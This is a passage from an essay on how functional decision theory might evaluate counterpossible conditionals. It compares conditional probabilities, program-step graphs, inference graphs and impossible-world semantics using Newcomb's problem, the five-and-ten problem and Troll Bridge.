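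Conditional probabilities also lead to a mathematical version of the smoking lesion problem. Suppose an agent can take $1,000 or leave it, and she receives $1,000,000 if a certain distant digit of π is even. Nobody has predicted her choice, but her program calculates that digit while making the decision, and the result influences her. By her current estimates, even and odd are equally likely, and she will leave the $1,000 with probability 0.9 if the digit is even and 0.1 if it is odd. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 if she leaves the money and 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000 if she takes it. She therefore leaves it, even though her choice cannot affect the digit.

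If she could see the digit before choosing, the tickle defence would apply and she would take the $1,000. If she can't see it, the market contains no information about whether the digit depends on her choice or her choice depends on the digit.

### Options the agent expects not to take

The calculation becomes unreliable as an option's probability approaches zero. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt the convention that every statement has a conditional probability of 1 when the condition has probability zero. If two-boxing had probability zero, "the box is full" and "the box is empty" would both be certain conditional on it, which is the first failure that a theory of counterpossibles has to avoid. Garrabrant and colleagues say that readers may ignore such cases, but an agent who has nearly made up her mind can't ignore them.

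A low price above zero can also mislead her. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, the market gives "I get $10" a probability of p, conditional on "I take the $10". A trader can bet against this by

- selling one share of "I take the $10 and get $10";
- buying p shares of "I take the $10".

The sale brings in exactly what the purchase costs. If the agent takes the $5, all these shares are worthless and the trader breaks even.

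*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a wealthy trader that can use conditional bets of this kind to push down the estimated value of the $10 until the agent takes the $5. The trader's bets about the $5 are accurate, and its bets about the $10 are void because the agent never takes the $10, so it keeps its wealth and can do the same in the next round. The essay compares this to the misleading proofs that made an earlier agent take the $5.

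The usual repair is exploration. *Musings on Exploration* explains that an agent takes an action if she becomes sufficiently certain that she won't. A trader who has bet on a false claim about that action then loses money. Exploration is the probabilistic counterpart of the chicken rule. In *An environment for studying counterfactuals*, one participant dismisses it as "a hack", arguing that an agent who is still thinking already has enough natural uncertainty about what she will do. Another asks why, in that case, nearly all algorithms that learn which of several levers pays best rely on exploration.

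Exploration causes a different problem when the agent is being predicted. *Predictable Exploration* points out that exploring shows the agent what happens when she takes an action *unpredictably*. Suppose she nearly always one-boxes, and two-boxes only when a random device tells her to explore. The predictor can't foresee the device's output, so the box is always full and exploring earns her $1,001,000. She therefore moves towards two-boxing, like the reinforcement learners that kept a separate estimate for each act, and ends up with $1,000 a round.

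If she explores on a schedule that the predictor can foresee, and her own market can predict it too, she already knows what she will do each time, and the option she won't take again has a probability near zero.

Even a perfect method of exploring would help only an agent who faces the same kind of problem many times. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets their definition if one ruins its beliefs on a single day, for example by setting every price to zero on day 23. The definition therefore guarantees nothing about a choice an agent makes only once, on day 23, and logical dependence matters most in such one-off choices.

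### Supposing only what one does not know

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with Fermat's last theorem. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, they would have said that non-modular elliptic curves would exist. Now that the theorem has been proved, in 1994, any answer follows logically from its being false, including 1 = 2. Until the market rules out that possibility, the probabilities it assigns to the consequences are probably reasonable, but Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved this.

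A proposal from the online discussion turns the 1993 attitude into a rule. A counterfactual about mathematics is valid for a reasoner if and only if its supposition is consistent with what she explicitly knows. Facts that she could establish only by a further calculation don't count until she has done that calculation. Someone who has never tried to factorise 3871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that its square has exactly three divisors. If she then divides 3871 by 7 and gets 553, the supposition becomes invalid and she discards what she inferred from it.

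An agent can reason in the same way about her own output. While deliberating, she doesn't know what her algorithm will return, so she may suppose "one-box" and then "two-box", and compare the results. Once she has decided, she can validly suppose only the output she chose.

This describes ordinary deliberation well, but once she works out the answer, she can no longer say what would have happened if she had chosen differently, so she can't explain why her choice was right. Taylor gave up a similar view partly because two reasoners who have done different amounts of calculation can disagree about such questions.

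The agent might also work out the answer before she has compared the options. If she knows that she follows FDT and that FDT recommends one-boxing, she already knows that her algorithm won't return "two-box". Under the rule, she then can't suppose that it does, which she needs to do to evaluate two-boxing. One of FDT's advantages over EDT was that its equation lets her evaluate two-boxing even when she is certain that she won't do it.

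If she pretends not to know her output by setting aside only the statement "my algorithm returns 'one-box'", she can derive it again from what FDT recommends. She would have to set aside enough of her knowledge to block every such derivation, while keeping whatever connects her output to the forecast.

### A graph of program steps

An intervention on a graph makes this kind of separation by cutting some connections and keeping others. According to Kocurek, some philosophers have extended causal models with nodes for facts that could not have been otherwise. FDT's output node represents such a fact. In a causal model, we can test the direction of an arrow by changing one variable and observing the other. Moving the barometer's needle, for example, doesn't bring a storm. We can't change mathematical facts to run such a test, so a graph of them needs some other basis for its arrows.

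One way to build the graph is to follow the order in which a program computes its values. Each node is one of these values, and arrows run to it from the values used to compute it. To evaluate an action, the agent sets the value that represents her choice and reruns the later steps.

This works well in several of the cases that caused trouble above. In the five-and-ten problem, she sets her choice to $10, reruns the rest of the program and gets $10. In the problem about π, the program calculates the digit before it makes the choice, so changing the choice doesn't change the digit, and she takes the $1,000. She also crosses Troll Bridge, because whether arithmetic is consistent doesn't depend on her decision to cross.

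Newcomb's problem shows the weakness. Suppose the following program describes the world:

```
def U():
    a = A()                          (the predictor's run)
    if a = "one-box":  box = 1,000,000
    else:              box = 0
    b = A()                          (the agent's own choice)
    if b = "one-box":  return box
    else:              return box + 1,000
```

The agent's choice is b, and the contents of the box depend only on a. Setting b by hand doesn't change the box, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and she two-boxes, as CDT recommends. But a programmer could save time by replacing "b = A()" with "b = a", since running the same program twice gives the same result. A single run of A then determines both the box and the choice. Setting its result to "one-box" gives $1,000,000 and setting it to "two-box" gives $1,000, so she one-boxes. Her decision therefore depends on this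 shortcut, even though the original and shortened programs always return the same payoff.

A defender could require every run of A to share one node. This fixes the example, but it doesn't help if the predictor runs a translation of A into another programming language, or proves what A returns without running it. A broader rule that merges all provably equal values would count any program that always returns "one-box" as a copy of the agent.

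The order of calculation can be just as arbitrary as the number of runs. One program might add 6288 and 1048 to get 7336, while another subtracts 1048 from 7336 to get 6288. The first program's graph has an arrow from 6288 to 7336, and the second's has the reverse, although both programs use the same fact of arithmetic.

### A graph of inferences

A graph whose nodes are statements avoids this dependence on code, because equivalent programs have the same provable outputs. Its arrows would run from premises to whatever follows from them, starting from the axioms. But many statements follow from each other. For example, one can infer 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 from 2 + 2 = 4, and vice versa. The direction of the arrows therefore carries little information, and recomputing around a cycle may give different results depending on where one starts.

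The changes also spread too far. Any sum can be rewritten to include 2 + 2, so replacing 4 with 5 would alter almost every other sum. Cutting only the arrows into "2 + 2 = 4" doesn't help, because the double negation, "it is not the case that 2 + 2 is not 4", can be proved separately and implies the original statement.

One attempt in the online discussion therefore does without arrows. It treats every inference as a reversible substitution, so a proof is a path through the graph from a trivial truth to the statement proved. To find out what would follow from a supposition, the reasoner

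1. picks a set of statements that blocks every path to the conclusion she is interested in;
2. replaces some of them with their negations;
3. checks whether a path leads from the altered set to the conclusion or to its negation.

The whole difficulty is that the author couldn't find a rule for picking the set when the supposition is a single statement. Suppose the agent wants to know whether the opaque box would be full. She could block the paths at "my run returns 'one-box'" and "the predictor's run returns 'one-box'". If she negates only the first statement, the box stays full and she takes both boxes. If she negates both, the box is empty. She can use the construction to calculate the consequences of either decision, but not to determine whether changing her choice should also change the forecast.

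### Counterfactuals about what computers could do

Philosophers have usually studied what counterpossibles, conditionals with impossible antecedents, mean instead of how to calculate whether they are true. In the standard theory, a conditional is true if its consequent holds in the most similar possible worlds where its antecedent holds. No possible world satisfies an impossible antecedent, so every counterpossible is automatically true. One can avoid this by adding impossible worlds, where contradictions or mathematical falsehoods can hold, and ranking them by similarity too.

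The best evidence that some counterpossibles are false comes from computer science. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, discusses three problems that no algorithm can solve:

- the validity problem: which sentences of a standard logical language are logically valid;
- the halting problem: which programs eventually stop;
- arithmetical truth: which sentences about whole numbers are true.

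Two counterfactuals can start from the same impossible supposition and differ in truth value. For example, it is true that if an algorithm could solve the validity problem, an algorithm could also solve the halting problem, but false that an algorithm could then also identify the arithmetical truths.

Computer scientists show this by imagining a machine connected to an "oracle", a store of correct answers to every question about validity. The machine can use those answers to work out whether any given program halts, but not whether any given arithmetical statement is true.

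Timothy Williamson defends the standard theory, on which every counterpossible is true, and thinks people are mistaken when they judge counterpossibles to be false. Jenny replies that this would deprive an established science of its subject, which is how the solvability of some unsolvable problems would follow from the solvability of others. If every counterpossible were true, each unsolvable problem would trivially make all the others solvable, and the science could study only which problems are solvable at all. Jenny recommends giving up the standard theory's treatment of impossible suppositions. He still ranks impossible worlds by similarity, and he derives the ranking from the mathematics of which problems reduce to which.

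This is good news for FDT because it shows that some counterpossibles have a rigorous theory. An agent might try to copy the method by imagining an oracle that answers "two-box" to the question "What does my algorithm return?", and working out what the predictor would forecast if it consulted the oracle.

An important difference is that Jenny's oracle gives correct answers. The only impossible part is that an algorithm produces them, and no ordinary program can show that they are wrong. The agent's oracle gives a false answer, which anyone can check by running her program. A predictor that consults the oracle forecasts two-boxing, while one that runs a translation of her code still forecasts one-boxing. She would therefore have to decide which calculations consult the oracle, just as she had to decide which program steps share a node.

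### What "my algorithm" refers to

Kocurek accepts CDT and grants FDT's verdicts only for the sake of discussion. He argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles to reach those verdicts, because "my algorithm" has two readings. On the *rigid* reading, it always refers to the function the agent actually runs, as "Joe Biden" always refers to the same man. It is impossible for that function to have returned something else. On the *non-rigid* reading, it refers to whichever function she runs in the situation she is imagining, as "the president" might refer to someone else if an election had gone differently. She could have run a different function, so "if my algorithm had returned something else" is an ordinary counterfactual.

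According to Kocurek, the non-rigid reading still recommends one-boxing, smoking, and staying in Damascus. In Newcomb's problem, if the agent ran an algorithm that two-boxes, the predictor would very probably have detected this and left the opaque box empty. He also thinks this reading fits human agents better, since few people know which algorithm they use.

The two readings give the same results for an agent who satisfies Kocurek's condition of Counterfactual Robustness, which requires her to be certain that she would still run her actual algorithm even if it had returned something different. A person might become certain of this after years of therapy or repeated brain scans, or by becoming so convinced of a decision theory that she would follow it whatever it recommended. A program that can read its own source code is more likely to meet the condition, and Kocurek notes that FDT's developers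 had artificial agents in mind from the beginning.

This does reduce the problem, but FDT loses one of its most distinctive verdicts. A psychological twin might have come to reason like the agent independently, on another planet with another history. If the agent had run a different algorithm, this twin would presumably still have run the old one. So on the non-rigid reading the agent's choice makes no difference to the twin's, and she should defect. An agent who wants to cooperate with the independent twin still has to suppose that the algorithm they share returned a different output.

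### Probabilities in an impossible world

Schwarz raises a technical worry about such suppositions. If the agent supposes that a statement A is both true and false, it seems that A and not-A should each have a probability of 1. But by the rules of probability, the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Kocurek answers by separating the agent's word "not" from the theorist's. Intuitionist logicians, for example, don't accept that every statement is either true or false. A theorist can describe an intuitionist as giving "A or not-A", in the intuitionist's sense of "not", a probability below 1. The theorist can still use the ordinary "not" to say that the probabilities of the intuitionist accepting and not accepting a sentence add up to 1. Similarly, an agent can be certain of "A and not-A", in her own sense of "not", without breaking any rule of probability stated with the theorist's "not".

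He then suggests that supposing an impossibility means changing how one interprets words. A person who asks what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 3159 considers other things that "+" or "1048" might have meant. People are good at reasoning about alternative interpretations, so this proposal might explain how they know that some counterpossibles are true. It also yields the same logic for simple counterfactual sentences as a theory with impossible worlds.

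The agent faces the same difficulty here, because giving "my algorithm returns 'two-box'" an alternative meaning doesn't by itself determine whether a box contains money. She has to decide how far the new interpretation extends, and in particular whether it covers the program that the predictor ran. Kocurek admits that context must determine which interpretations are reasonable and that this isn't a complete theory.

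### Which impossible world is relevant?

*Contaminated Worlds Theory*, an essay from August 2025 or later, shows how wide the choice is by listing ways to understand a world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Addition might work normally except for that pair of numbers. Then 1 + 6288 + 1047 would still be 7336, but the order of adding would matter. "+" might mean subtraction. "1048" might refer to some other number. Or people might write everything to the right of an equals sign in base 16.

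The same question arises when we suppose that FDT recommends two-boxing. FDT might be a different procedure throughout, or the same procedure with an exception for this one problem. Which of these we suppose can change what the agent should do. Suppose a predictor relies on how she behaved last year in a slightly different version of Newcomb's problem. If her whole procedure had been different, she would probably have two-boxed last year, and the opaque box would now be empty. If the exception applies only to today's problem, she still one-boxed last year, and the box is full.

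The essay proposes using the explosion of consequences to get around the problem. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing allows one to prove anything, including 0 = 1, while supposing that it recommends one-boxing doesn't. So an agent could discard every "contaminated" world, meaning one in which everything is provable, and do what FDT recommends in the world that remains. The author thinks this probably won't work, partly because FDT has no system of axioms yet and partly because failing to find a proof that a world is consistent doesn't show that it is contaminated.

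A more basic problem is that the test identifies what an algorithm returns rather than what it should return. If a program always chooses the alphabetically first option, the test would discard every world where it chooses anything else. FDT is supposed to recommend an output by comparing the payoffs of several, but the test leaves only one to compare.

Logicians continue to work on the general theory, most recently in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But a semantics that an agent can use must do more than make some counterpossibles false. Suppose her algorithm actually returns "one-box", the predictor is perfect, and she considers two impossible worlds where it returns "two-box":

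| | Forecast | Opaque box | What matches the actual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Two-boxing | Empty | The predictor is right |
| World 2 | One-boxing | Full | The forecast and the contents of the box |

Two-boxing would bring her $1,000 if World 1 is more similar to the actual world and $1,001,000 if World 2 is, so she should one-box in the first case and two-box in the second. A theory of impossible worlds can accommodate either ranking, so a causal decision theorist could adopt it without changing any of her views. Jenny could take his ranking from an existing branch of mathematics, but nobody has found a comparable source for FDT's ranking.

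The table below applies the six tests to the main constructions. It omits the graph of inferences, whose results depend on which statements the reasoner chooses to change.

| The account must… | Conditional probabilities | Graph of program steps | Impossible worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| give informative answers about impossible outputs | Passes while she is unsure of her choice | Passes | Passes, given a ranking |
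| find every computation of the algorithm | Passes for patterns the market has learned | Fails for translated code and for proofs | Depends on the ranking |
| separate predictors from correlates | Fails for the digit of π | Passes for the digit of π | Depends on the ranking |
| allow partial dependence | Passes | Fails | No measure of it yet |
| stay stable when the agent reasons about herself | Fails in the five-and-ten problem without exploration | Passes the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge | Depends on the ranking |
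| suit an agent with limited computing power | Computable, but far too slow | Passes if the rest of the program is quick to run | Provides no procedure to run |

Conditional probabilities and program steps have nearly opposite strengths, so an agent could try to combine them by assigning probabilities to several graphs and averaging their recommendations. In Newcomb's problem, she might be 10% confident in a graph where the forecast depends on her output and 90% confident in one where it doesn't. One-boxing would then be better by roughly 0.1 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $99,000. But two-boxing would be better if she were only 0.01% confident in the first graph, so she needs a reason to be 10% confident rather than 0.01%. Her market can't provide one, because both graphs make the same predictions about everything she will ever observe and differ only about outputs that her algorithm doesn't return.

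Kocurek suggests that artificial agents could use machine learning to find the rankings or graphs that earn them the most in typical situations. That might be enough for an engineer, but it would make earnings the standard for accepting counterpossibles. This brings back the dispute over whether the agent deserves credit for the predictor's million.
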